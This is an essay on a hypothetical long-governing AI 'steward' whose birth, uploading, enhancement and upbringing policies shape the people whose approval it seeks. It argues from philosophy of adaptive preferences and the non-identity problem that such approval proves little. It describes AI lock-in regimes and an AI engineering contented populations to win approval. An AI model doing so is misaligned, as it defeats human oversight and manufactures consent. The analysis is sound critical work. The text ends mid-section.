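# When a governing AI's choices decide which people will exist and what they will want

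## A governing AI that shapes the people it serves

A steward is an artificial intelligence that governs, or holds decisive power, over a long period and whose job is to act for humanity and its descendants. An obvious instruction to give a steward is to defer to the people affected, including people who do not exist yet, by doing what they want. But the steward's policies on birth, mind uploading, enhancement and upbringing determine who those people will be and what they will want, so almost any policy may win the approval of the people who live under it.

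This circularity arises because a governing AI's policies affect both who exists and what people prefer. A single policy usually does both, which makes the two effects easy to confuse, but a remedy for one can leave the other unchanged.

### Who has discussed such an arrangement

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to this problem early. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI, if somebody knows how to give it a goal at all, should carry out what humankind would wish for with more knowledge, more time to think and a better character. On the reading in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the wishes that count are those of humans who currently exist, so this isn't quite deference to future people. But Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to look ahead for things people would come to regret: "if we predictably scream later,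 the rules change now." The AI's own output would be one of the main forces shaping the future it was looking at. The paper leaves this circularity unresolved, and Yudkowsky admitted he was still pondering how to keep it from becoming "an infinite recursion".

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve scenarios for life after advanced AI from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Two of them involve something like a steward. In "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In "Protector God", the AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and hides well enough that many doubt it exists. Both descriptions rely on how people feel about the arrangement, but those feelings are poor evidence of its merits until we know whether the AI helped produce them.

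Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a way such a regime could last, taken from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can.) A dominant power writes a constitution and builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. It gives that AGI control of the country, or makes every military and police machine loyal to the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. The constitution could contain any instruction, including "respect what future people want". That instruction would stay fixed for as long as the regime lasted, even as the people it refers to kept changing.

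MacAskill also mentions, in a footnote to *Better Futures* (2025), a society run by AI systems that have converged on the right moral view and act on it. Those systems would not need to defer, since people ask an AI to defer when they don't trust it, or themselves, to know the right view.

### The levers

A steward can influence which people are born by deciding whether to offer young couples a house at 25 or at 35, whether to pay for fertility treatment, and whether clinics may choose among embryos and for what traits. It can also create new minds directly. Forethought expects that the vast majority of the beings people create after AGI will be AIs, whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents will probably be able to choose their biological children's preferences too, given good enough technology.

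Whether the AIs belong among the people a steward serves depends on whether they have experiences. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle. The survey's figures for their creation were 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100. Sixty-seven opinions are limited evidence, but they are enough to make it odd to leave digital minds out. If digital minds are included, the range of people a steward could bring about becomes very wide, because biological minds are only a small part of the range of possible minds, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*.

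Uploading means running a person's mind as software, which can then be copied. Forethought imagines Stalin being uploaded in the 1950s and copied into every seat in the Politburo and every post in the police and the army. A well-meaning steward could also fill a society with its supporters, just by deciding who may upload first and how many copies each person may make. Approval of the steward would rise without anyone changing their mind, because there would be more copies of the people who approve. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) raise the related worry that consent protects a digital mind poorly if somebody engineered the consent, or if one unusually compliant mind can multiply until it makes up a whole exploited class.

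Enhancement changes people who already exist. People can now alter their own preferences only clumsily, by changing their friends or what they watch, meditating, or taking drugs. Forethought argues that digital people could edit their preferences directly, and that biological people might eventually do something similar. Some would use this power to make a preference permanent. A believer, for example, might choose to want to obey a particular teacher, and to want to keep that desire. A governing AI can influence these choices without forcing anyone, because it decides which changes are legal, which are free, and which have a waiting list.

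Upbringing is the oldest way of shaping people, and it shows why a governing AI can't avoid shaping them by declining to intervene. Yudkowsky considers an AI that gives every individual, infants included, whatever that individual's own extrapolated wishes call for. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human being. That expectation comes from its genes and its parents. An AI guided only by the infant's mind might set the child on a quite different course, which would be as large an intervention as any school. A governing AI with no population policy also still influences which people are born, because its housing and tax policies affect who meets whom and when.

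Forethought thinks that if a dictatorship can design its citizens, they will more likely endorse the regime than secretly hate it, because their designers will have made sure of it. The regime will then have little need to watch them. Forethought therefore considers the common picture of a bad outcome, in which people secretly hate their rulers, out of date.

### Changing who exists and changing someone who exists

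Some uses of these levers change which person exists, such as delaying a conception, picking one embryo over another, or designing a new digital mind. Others, such as schooling or an enhancement that someone receives at thirty, change a person who would exist anyway.

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most later work on the subject, invented a pair of medical programmes that isolate the difference, which Wolf (2009) describes in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*. Under one programme, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that will disable the child, and treat it. Under the other, they test women who hope to conceive, and advise those with a different, untreatable condition to wait two months until it passes. There is money for only one programme, and either would result in 1,000 children a year being born without the disability rather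 than with it. If the government cancels the pregnancy tests, a thousand children a year will be disabled who would otherwise have been healthy. If it cancels the tests before conception, the thousand disabled children would otherwise never have existed, because their mothers would have waited and had other children. Parfit thought that this makes no moral difference to which programme should get the money, and Wolf agrees.

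Sorting an act into one group or the other requires a theory of what makes someone the same person, and the theories disagree about cases such as uploading. If continuity of memory and character is enough, the upload is the person who was scanned, and uploading is a drastic enhancement. If a person has to keep the same living brain, the upload is somebody new, and uploading is more like birth. Two uploads from a single scan are awkward for every theory, because they are not identical to each other and so can't both be identical to the original.

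Philosophers also disagree about how genes and conception bear on identity. Parfit held what he called the Time-Dependence Claim, that if your parents had not conceived you when they did, you would never have existed. Clark Wolf partly disagrees. He begins with cases in which genes don't settle identity. Identical twins share their genes but are two people, and a patient whose doctors altered the DNA in every cell would be the same person afterwards. Wolf then imagines a child born to your parents on your birthday, who looks and acts exactly as you did but whose genes differ in some way that only a laboratory could detect. He asks why we should call this a different child, when we wouldn't say so if the only difference were the shape of the child's nose.

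The imagined child is a convenient example, since the genetic differences that come with a different conception usually show. Wolf draws a fairly modest conclusion from such cases. "Identity" is vague and has several senses, and the right one depends on the purpose at hand. A will that leaves money to "John and Mitzi's fourth child" refers to whichever child fills that place, whatever its genes. Wolf claims only that the Time-Dependence Claim is false on one sense of "identity", and that this sense is often the one that matters morally.

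### The non-identity problem

The Time-Dependence Claim and an ordinary idea about harm together lead to the non-identity problem, which is that a policy cannot have made people worse off if they would never have existed without it. Parfit's best-known illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* discusses, is a community's choice between depleting and conserving its natural resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse after that.

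Two definitions first. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On an impersonal view, outcomes can be ranked by how well off people are in them, whoever those people are. The argument then goes:

1. Under Depletion, the people who live after the first two centuries have lives that are worth living, but much poorer than the lives other people would have had under Conservation.
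2. None of these later people would have existed under Conservation, which would have changed the timing of conceptions all over the world.
3. If someone's life is worth living, a choice without which that person would never have existed does not leave that person worse off.
4. So Depletion is worse for none of the later people.
5. Depletion is slightly better, and so not worse, for the people who live before then.
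6. An outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone (the person-affecting view).
7. So the outcome of Depletion is not worse than the outcome of Conservation.

Very few people are happy with line 7. Line 2 is not certain, but over two centuries it is very likely to be true. Parfit asked how many of us could truthfully say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented the railway or the motor car.

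So we must either reject an earlier line or accept line 7. The common response is to reject line 6 and rank outcomes impersonally. The philosopher David Boonin keeps line 6 and accepts the conclusion where the lives are worth living. He explains the discomfort by saying that people who are badly off have usually been made worse off by something, and readers carry that association over to a case where it doesn't hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly replies that philosophers have been well aware of the difference between being badly off and having been made worse off ever since Parfit, and they still think Depletion is wrong. Others hold that a choice can be bad for a person, or can wrong them, without leaving them worse off.

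Wolf rejects line 2 in the sense that matters. Someone who rolls boulders down a mountain for fun wrongs whoever is on the path below. Similarly, Wolf argues, the future people who suffer from Depletion have a complaint as *the people whose interests the choice affects*, and under that description they are worse off than they would have been. Parfit had considered a related view and thought it absurd, because it implies that he, the second of three children, would have been his own younger sister if his mother had conceived no child when she conceived him. Wolf replies that "the second child" is the right way to pick someone out for some purposes, such as reading a will, but need not be for all of them. Wolf concedes that cases in which the *number* of people varies raise a further question, and leaves it for another occasion.

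In Parfit's example, the new people are a side effect of the community's energy policy. A steward that can select embryos or design minds chooses them deliberately, which puts it in a worse position. A closer parallel is a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave for $50,000. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the child would very probably not exist. Most people still find the couple's conduct outrageous.

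The other difference is that the argument excuses only those drawbacks that a person could not have escaped while still existing. Suppose a steward could have created the very same digital mind and given it a better life. Then that mind is worse off than it might have been, in the plainest sense, and line 3 is no defence. (Some of what the philosopher David Heyd has written suggests that even this would be no wrong, so long as the creator was free not to create the person at all. That is a hard doctrine to hand to a steward, which has just that freedom over nearly everyone.)

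### Three policies

An example with made-up numbers shows how this bears on deference. A steward has to choose between policies A, B and C. Each leads to a population of the same size, but nobody would exist under more than one policy. The A-people want safety and company, the B-people want exploration, and the steward designs the C-people to have few wants. Each of these groups, and the generation alive at the time of the choice, rates all three outcomes out of 10.

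| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating by A-people | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Rating by B-people | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Rating by C-people | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Rating by the present generation | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Capability level | 6 | 8 | 2 |

When the A-people give outcome B a 5, they are judging what life is like there by their own tastes. The 5 can't be a measure of how well off they are in outcome B, because they aren't in it. The bottom row is a different kind of figure. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as to be healthy, to learn or to leave, whether or not one wants to use it, so an observer can fill in that row without asking anybody what they want. (It will matter for proposals to set a floor, a minimum level that everyone the steward brings about must reach.)

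In each of the top three rows, people give their highest rating to the policy that produced them (9 for A, 8 for B, and 10 for C). All three policies are self-validating, meaning that the people a policy produces prefer it to the alternatives.

The steward might treat deference as a veto and reject any policy if the people living under it would rather have had a different one. That isn't true of any of the three policies, so the veto rules out none of them. The steward could announce any of the three and truthfully report that the people living under it are glad of it.

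Or the steward might treat deference as a target and look for the policy with the highest approval among the people it produces. Those approval scores are 9, 8 and 10, so the steward picks C. All the other raters put C last, with scores of 3, 2 and 1, and it has by far the lowest capability level. C wins because people with few wants are easy to satisfy completely. The C-people never had to adjust to anything, so their preferences aren't quite what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options.

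Deference includes the present generation, which gives C a 1, but they are only one generation, and a steward governs for a long time. Suppose the steward adds up everyone's approval, and the people its policy produces outnumber the present generation by *n* to one. The totals are then 9*n* + 5 for A, 8*n* + 7 for B and 10*n* + 1 for C. B has the highest total when *n* is below 2, A when *n* is between 2 and 4, and C when *n* is above 4. C then stays highest however long the steward goes on governing.

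The target reading does assume that figures can be compared across rows, whereas the veto needs only their order within each row. To pick C as the most approved policy, a steward has to know that a C-person's 10 stands for more satisfaction than an A-person's 9, and it is far from obvious that anyone could establish this for minds built so differently. Comparing how strongly each group prefers its own outcome to its second choice doesn't help either, because the lead is four points in every case (9 over 5, 8 over 4 and 10 over 6). A steward that gives up on comparing the rows is left with only the veto, which gives it no guidance.

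Some of this difficulty would remain even if a better theory of identity solved the non-identity problem. Suppose Wolf is right that the A-people, B-people and C-people are, for moral purposes, the same future population under three descriptions. We can then ask which policy is best for them. But what they want will still depend on which policy they grow up under, and every figure in the table stays the same.

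## How people come to want what they are given, and what their approval shows

People adjust their wants to their circumstances, and philosophers have argued for decades about how much such wants should count. In *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1982) used the fable of a fox that sees ripe grapes out of its reach and decides that they are sour. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. But it thinks them sour only because it is convinced that it can't have them, so Elster argued that its opinion is a poor reason for leaving it without any. He called preferences that form in this way adaptive. The economist von Weizsäcker (2013) uses "adaptive preferences" in a different, technical sense in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*.

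If people always came to prefer whatever they had, every policy would satisfy them, and a ruler whose only aim was to satisfy them would have no reason to choose one policy over another. Real people adapt less than that, and not all of their adaptation is suspect.

### Telling sour grapes from learning and planning

Elster borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A farm labourer earns less than a factory worker but would rather stay in the country. If he moves to the city, he may come to prefer it, either because he has learned what city life is like or because he has merely got used to it. Elster's test is to send him back to the country. He will still prefer the city if he learned something, but will go back to preferring the country if he had only got used to the city.

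An irreversible change in what people want is a useful sign that they have learned something, but not proof, because addictions can also be irreversible and people sometimes unlearn things. Still, it suggests that we should give more weight to people who have lived both ways. Elster considered a policy of letting everyone try the alternatives without committing themselves. People who grew up alternately in town and country would choose with better information, but he thought they would have less character.

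Deliberate character planning is harder to separate from sour grapes. Someone who knows that an option is closed may shape their tastes to suit the options that remain, as the Stoics advised, and Elster does not object to this. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives several ways to tell the two apart, which Colburn (2011) collects in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*. The fox in the fable disparages what it can't have, tends to overdo it, and doesn't notice its tastes changing, because a drive is changing them. A planner usually learns to value what is available, can stop when wants and possibilities match, and acts on preferences about what to prefer.

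Colburn treats the contrasts about running down and overdoing as descriptions of typical cases, and thinks the others fail as definitions. Arising unconsciously can't be what is wrong with a preference, since hunger and sleepiness arise that way and nobody objects to them. An example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman raises a problem for the appeal to preferences about preferences. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and also strongly wants not to have such disobedient desires. If her wish to be obedient wins and she becomes content to wash the dishes, Elster's scheme seems to count that as planning, although her dislike of washing them looks more independent than her wish to obey.

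Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. This fits the fox quite well, since it could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour while recognising that it believed so only because it couldn't reach them.

Elster acknowledged that he never found a positive definition of an autonomous preference. In *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986), he instead lists processes that keep a preference from being autonomous, such as adapting to what is possible, conforming to other people, and clinging to old habits. He writes that in each case the source of the change lies outside the person. A steward is clearly an outside source, but so is a parent.

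### Contentment among the deprived

Elster's complaint is about autonomy. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes it from the criticism made by Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who start from people living in severe deprivation. Sen's examples include the beggar, the landless labourer and the dominated housewife, who learn to take pleasure in small mercies and not to wish for much. Their satisfaction then hides how little they have. Sen cited a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were if anything the more deprived group.

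In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes women she met in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't protest, because she knew this was how things were. Vasanti spent years in an abusive marriage. At the time, she seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. She later left and began helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

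Nussbaum's most telling case comes from a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, where she talked to severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards their discontent rose sharply. They petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, protected their food from flies, and washed more often. They liked the changes and would not have gone back. An official who judged the programme by how satisfied the villagers were with their conditions would have called it a failure.

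Nussbaum's evidence comes from conversations, with no comparison group, and she met the women after the programme had influenced them. A sceptic could say that the government had replaced one set of manufactured wants with another. Nussbaum is familiar with this objection, because feminists who challenge contented women are often accused of brainwashing them. But dirty water makes people ill whatever they think of it, and the women had experienced both ways of living, as Elster thought an informed judge should.

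Nussbaum places her view between two extremes. "Subjective welfarism" counts all existing preferences equally and bases social policy on some way of adding them up. "Platonism" bases policy on what is really good, regardless of what people want. Deference, as a rule for a steward, is close to subjective welfarism with future people included. It shares the weakness Nussbaum finds in that view, which gives no reason to change the wage structure as long as Jayamma accepts it. Nussbaum instead starts from a list of central capabilities and gives people's desires a supporting role.

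Adaptation isn't always bad. A violinist who loses two fingers and comes to love teaching has adapted to a smaller set of options, but it would be presumptuous to tell her that her love of teaching doesn't count. Breakey notes that few commentators would dismiss adapted preferences entirely. One could let people judge their own adapted preferences, so that if the violinist thinks about hers and stands by it, it is as good a reason for action as any other preference she has. That seems right for the violinist, but it is less reassuring for Friedman's obedient wife, who might also stand by her preference, because the upbringing that shaped it also shaped how she reflects on it. Requiring her to reflect with full knowledge of every alternative would set a standard that nobody's preferences could meet.

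The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, looks beyond the person's own appraisal. She considers an adapted preference suspect when it is at odds with the person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that are bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give it up after some reflection and under better conditions. She also warns outsiders against mistaking a bargain for a preference. A woman who lets her husband eat first may be as hungry as he is but have decided to wait for the sake of peace at home.

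### How far satisfaction follows circumstances

In the best-known study of adaptation, a small one from 1978, the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 22 people from the same areas who had won nothing, and 29 people whom accidents had recently paralysed. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The lottery figures fit the idea that people get used to anything, which the study is often cited to prove, but the accident victims were clearly less happy than the others. The researchers also had no measurements from before the accidents or the wins.

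Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, are better evidence. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used German and British panels to follow people for about seven years before and seven years after the onset of a long-term disability. Their well-being fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. In 2008 the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee used British panel data to estimate that people regain roughly 30% to 50% of the lost well-being, depending on how severe the disability is.

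Even on the more generous estimate, half of the loss remains, so the approval of ordinary people does carry information about their conditions. But these studies followed people who could remember something better. The women in Andhra Pradesh had known no other way of living, and their position is closer to that of anyone born under a steward.

### Wants that were there from the start

Aesop's fox wanted grapes before it despised them. If a breeder produced a fox with no taste for grapes, that fox would have given nothing up and would not be deceiving itself.

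The C-people of the earlier example, whom the steward designs to have few wants, are like the breeder's fox, and they pass most of the tests. A C-person has no earlier life to return to, as Elster's labourer does. The steward could still give C-people a year of wider opportunities and then ask which life they prefer. But if it has designed them not to enjoy exploration, they will return content, and their answer will look exactly like the informed preference of people who know both lives. The steward can also design their wants to survive reflection and better conditions, so they escape Khader's last condition too.

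The influence needn't be covert either. The steward can tell the C-people how and why it made them, and they can remain content. Colburn might reply that they still haven't decided on their preferences for themselves, but nobody decides on their first preferences. Elster's remark about sources outside the person is similarly too broad, because it counts against the wants of anyone raised by parents as well as those of the C-people.

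An ordinary upbringing lies somewhere in between. A baby has no views about religion or careers for its parents to override, but it is born with hunger, curiosity and a dislike of pain, which its parents didn't choose. Those are part of the reason human satisfaction adapts only so far. A steward that designs minds can choose these too, so the usual signs of an adaptive preference are least useful where the steward has the most power. The part of Nussbaum's and Khader's diagnosis that still applies to the C-people compares a life with some standard of a good one, rather than with what the person used to want.

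### From "they will be glad" to "so it is right"

Even if the people living under a policy have no suspect preferences and are well informed, reasonable and glad of the policy, their approval does not necessarily show that it was right.

People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she should work. That seems sensible. But a fourteen-year-old can reason in the same way that she should conceive a child now because she will love the child and be glad she did it, and most of us think she should wait.

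Harman suggests that a principle she calls Reflection for Desires might lie behind both pieces of reasoning. It holds that if you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or evaluate them, you should prefer it now. Harman thinks the young mother's later preference is reasonable, so she won't save the principle by saying that love has warped the mother's judgment. The mother isn't confused if she admits that things would have been better overall had she waited but still doesn't wish her child out of existence.

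Harman concludes that the principle is false. A similar principle for beliefs may well be true, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to want depends partly on whom one loves, which can change. When the mother looks back, what it is reasonable for her to want has changed because she now has a child she loves, not because she has new evidence that conceiving at fourteen was wise.

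In Harman's other main case, the same child exists whatever the parents decide. They have a deaf baby and must choose whether to give him a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. If they decline, deafness and deaf culture will shape his character. He will probably be glad to be who he is, and his parents, who will love him as he is, will be glad too. Harman thinks their gladness would be reasonable, but that they should still choose the implant because the benefits of deaf culture don't fully make up for what deafness rules out.

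The philosopher Dana Howard disagrees about deafness, and in *Transforming Others* (2015) sees too little reason to believe that the boy's life would go better with the implant. But Howard agrees that the parents can't settle the matter by predicting that they will be glad they refused it, and adds that predicting they will be glad they chose it would be just as bad an argument for the implant.

Harman's two cases match the two ways in which a steward shapes people. The teenager's decision determines who exists, so waiting would not have been better for the child she has. The parents' decision affects a child who would exist either way. If Harman is right about deafness, their son is worse off than he might have been, yet he is glad of their decision, and reasonably so. A steward that raised people but never influenced who is born could therefore still leave them worse off and receive their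 sincere thanks.

The choice between policies A, B and C is like the teenager's, and the people living under each policy would be glad it was chosen. If later gladness showed what the steward ought to do, the steward ought to adopt all three policies, which is impossible.

The C-people's gladness would leave open whether creating them was reasonable. So gladness doesn't show that each policy would be acceptable, or that the steward can't go wrong. Harman rejects the same inference in the teenager's case. If the girl waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that one, but it doesn't follow that conceiving at fourteen is also a reasonable choice.

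The strength of people's gladness is no better a guide, although a steward relies on it when it picks C for having the highest approval. In another of Harman's cases, Mary has four children and barely makes ends meet, and a fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the fifth, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will feel at most a mild satisfaction at having been prudent. Her gladness would be stronger after the worse choice because it would come from attachment to the child.

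Harman credits the philosopher Caspar Hare with pressing a simpler diagnosis on her, that perhaps you can't justify an act by a fact that depends on your doing it. This fits the steward's case, because the C-people's approval exists only if the steward chooses C. But Harman suspects the diagnosis is incomplete. There might be an act that someone ought to perform but would reasonably regret performing and would reasonably be glad to have avoided. The person would later prefer not to have performed it whatever they did, so the preference wouldn't depend on the act, but it would still be a bad guide. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist.

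Harman still thinks future gladness is usually a good reason to believe that a choice is right, but other facts can defeat it. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. These are exceptions in daily life, but when a steward chooses a population, this sort of attachment influences nearly everyone's gladness, because the people looking back are attached to one another and to being who they are.

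### Consent after the event

Governments and parents sometimes claim that the people they acted on have since agreed to what was done, which is a stronger claim than that they are glad of it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whose view Howard discusses, called such later agreement "future-oriented consent" and described parental paternalism as a wager that the child will come to see that it was wise.

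John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who considers using shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief with a different one. Afterwards the patient will sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought this endorsement was irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. In Howard's explanation of why, the psychiatrist says he may treat the patient because she will be glad he did. When asked why she will be glad, he can only answer that he will have treated her, which explains her consent but doesn't justify the treatment.

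But Howard thinks Rawls moves too quickly. Piano lessons also cause the appreciation that later vindicates them, and every value has causes. Howard asks instead whether the patient can now give reasons for her new view that hold up regardless of how she came to it. That test is sensible for a patient but weaker as a check on a steward, because an AI that can design a person's wants can presumably also supply the person with articulate reasons for them.

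As a remedy, Howard proposes looking at the attitudes people would have under every option. An old clown from the Fratellini family once blessed his father on French television for breaking his legs when he was a boy, so that he would walk comically. He would presumably also have been glad if his father had left his legs alone. But his gladness about the broken legs is suspect, because his father broke them to narrow his options to clowning, and he may simply have made the best of it. There is no similar reason to doubt the gladness he would have felt with sound legs. So the father should not have broken them, and he could have worked this out even if he thought clowning was the finest profession in the world. In the deaf child's case, Howard expects the child's gladness to be reasonable either way, so the parents have to decide on other grounds.

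On this comparison, all three policies lead to gladness and none to regret. A steward might still rule out C because it leaves people with far fewer opportunities, just as the father should have ruled out the broken legs. But this stretches the idea of an adaptive preference, because the C-people's wants were small from the beginning and never shrank to fit their options. This reason for ruling out C also rests on the capability level rather than anyone's consent, and it leaves A and B tied.

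Howard also separates accepting a result from endorsing the decision that led to it. A father gambles his child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be delighted and still think the father had no business gambling the money. Someone may likewise be glad to exist, and even like the life a steward has given them, while thinking the steward should not make people the way it made them. A poll that measures only satisfaction will miss this difference. It would be better to ask the C-people whether the steward should make more people like them, and why.

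### What approval can still show

People's reports about their own lives remain useful when we know what they are based on. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, imagines a mysterious box. Everyone who has opened it says the experience was wonderful, and seems to an observer to lead a more fulfilling life than before. It would be rational to open the box on this evidence, even without knowing what is inside. Harman admits that people's reasonable attachment to the lives they have can distort such testimony, but we can find out whether it has by talking to them. A parent's report that she is less lonely and that her days have more purpose is relevant to whether other people should have children, whereas a recommendation based on her being unable to bear life without her daughter tells us about her love for her daughter.

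Approval is also decent evidence that people are not in misery. Even people who adapt well don't usually endorse lives of constant pain or terror, so if a large population sincerely approves of its life, most of its members are probably not suffering badly. This assumes that their reports follow their feelings. A steward that designs minds could break that link, so someone other than the steward would have to check that it holds in those minds before treating their approval as evidence.

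Disapproval can be much stronger evidence than approval. Suppose a steward is so good at producing contentment that 99% of good policies win approval, and so do 95% of bad ones. If a policy is initially as likely to be good as bad, approval raises the probability that it is good from 50% to about 51%. Disapproval lowers it to about 17%, because bad policies meet disapproval five times as often as good ones. These numbers are invented, but the same asymmetry will appear whenever nearly every policy wins approval and the few that don't are mostly bad.

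People sometimes come to want what they don't have. Elster describes wants that adapt in the wrong direction, like those of a person who prefers London when in Paris and Paris when in London. Such a person's complaints are no reason to move them. Howard mentions Milo, the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth* who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. Knowing that he will be unhappy either way doesn't help anyone decide where to send him. In Andhra Pradesh, women grew more discontented as their lives improved, because a programme had taught them what to ask for. Their complaints were excellent evidence that the water was dirty, but no evidence against the programme.

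## When a choice creates the standard by which it is judged

When a policy has produced the people who review it, both their approval and their complaints are hard to interpret. A table can show why. Each option has a column and a row. The row represents the standpoint that would exist if someone chose that option, where a standpoint is a set of preferences or interests by which one can judge a policy. Each cell gives the value of the column's option from the row's standpoint.

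The ratings by the A-people, B-people and C-people in the earlier example form such a matrix, with rows 9, 5, 3; 4, 8, 2; and 6, 5, 10. The diagonal (9, 8, 10) shows how each group rates the policy that produced it. A policy is self-validating if its diagonal entry is the highest in its row, and self-defeating if another entry in that row is higher. In an ordinary decision, all the rows are the same because the choice doesn't change who exists or what they want, so any row gives the answer. When the rows differ, we have to decide which cells to compare.

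### One person with two possible sets of tastes

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2007) begins with an academic who can either take a job at Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever life he picks. In Bykvist's other case, a person deciding whether to marry will come to prefer whichever option they reject. Marriage would make them so perfectionist about marriage that their own would fall short, while staying single would leave them with easier standards and a wish to be married.

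Bykvist attaches figures to cases of both kinds. A positive number means that the person favours a life, a negative one that they disfavour it, and zero that they are indifferent. For the marriage case the figures could be these:

| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude if married | −2 | 0 |
| Attitude if single | 8 | 6 |

Which life a person prefers can depend on which life they are leading. Bykvist argues that the problem goes deeper, because two principles that look harmless contradict each other. The first is that a life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while living it. The second is that one life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you led. Suppose someone would rate life 1 at 0 and life 2 at −2 if they led life 1, but would rate life 1 at 8 and life 2 at 6 if they led life 2. By the first principle, life 2 is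 good for them because they would favour it while living it, and life 1 is not because they would be indifferent to it while living it, so life 1 can't be the better of the two. But by the second principle life 1 is better, because they would prefer it whichever life they led.

Bykvist keeps the principle about favouring and gives up the one about preferring. The principle about preferring can also lead in a circle among three lives, with each life better than the next and the last better than the first. He judges a life by how you feel about it when you are leading it, not by how you would have felt about it from some other life. So he compares the cells on the diagonal. The married self gives married life −2 and the single self gives single life 6, so this person is better off single, even though their single self would rate marriage higher still.

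Bykvist considers several other ways of using the matrix. Averaging each column would let the dislike of selves who never lead a life count against it. If you would love a life and have no regrets about it, it is hard to see why you are worse off because a self you never became would have hated it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a related weighted average. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie suggested lowering a life's score for the regret you would feel about the lives you didn't choose. Bykvist replies that a person's attitude to their life as a whole already takes account of any regret in it.

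Making every possible self fully informed would not be enough either. It helps if you want to be married only if you would go on liking it, but ideals are not usually conditional in this way. People can want to be honest even in a future in which they have stopped caring about honesty, and full information might not make their present and future selves agree.

Bykvist's comparison uses the entries 9, 8 and 10 for the three policies and selects C. A steward that treats deference as a target also selects C, for the same reason.

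Bykvist, however, was writing about one person's possible selves, not about different people. Like the target reading of deference, his rule needs a common scale. It works without one when one self likes its life and the other dislikes theirs. When both like their lives, he would compare how strongly each self prefers its life to something it is indifferent about. Without that measurement, the rule can only sort lives into good, neutral and bad, so it can't choose between the outcomes if all three groups favour their own. Bykvist also restricts his conclusion to lives that are equally desirable by any objective standard there may be. Someone who thinks that a capability level of 2 makes for a poorer life could exclude C for that reason, but the matrix doesn't include that judgement.

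The rule has a more awkward consequence for a steward. If the figures that generated the contradiction describe two policies instead of two lives, people living under either policy would prefer policy 1. But the diagonal entries are 0 for policy 1 and 6 for policy 2, so the rule selects policy 2, which is self-defeating, over policy 1, which is self-validating. Policy 2 scores higher because the people living under it rate both policies more highly than people living under policy 1 do.

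### Counting only actual people

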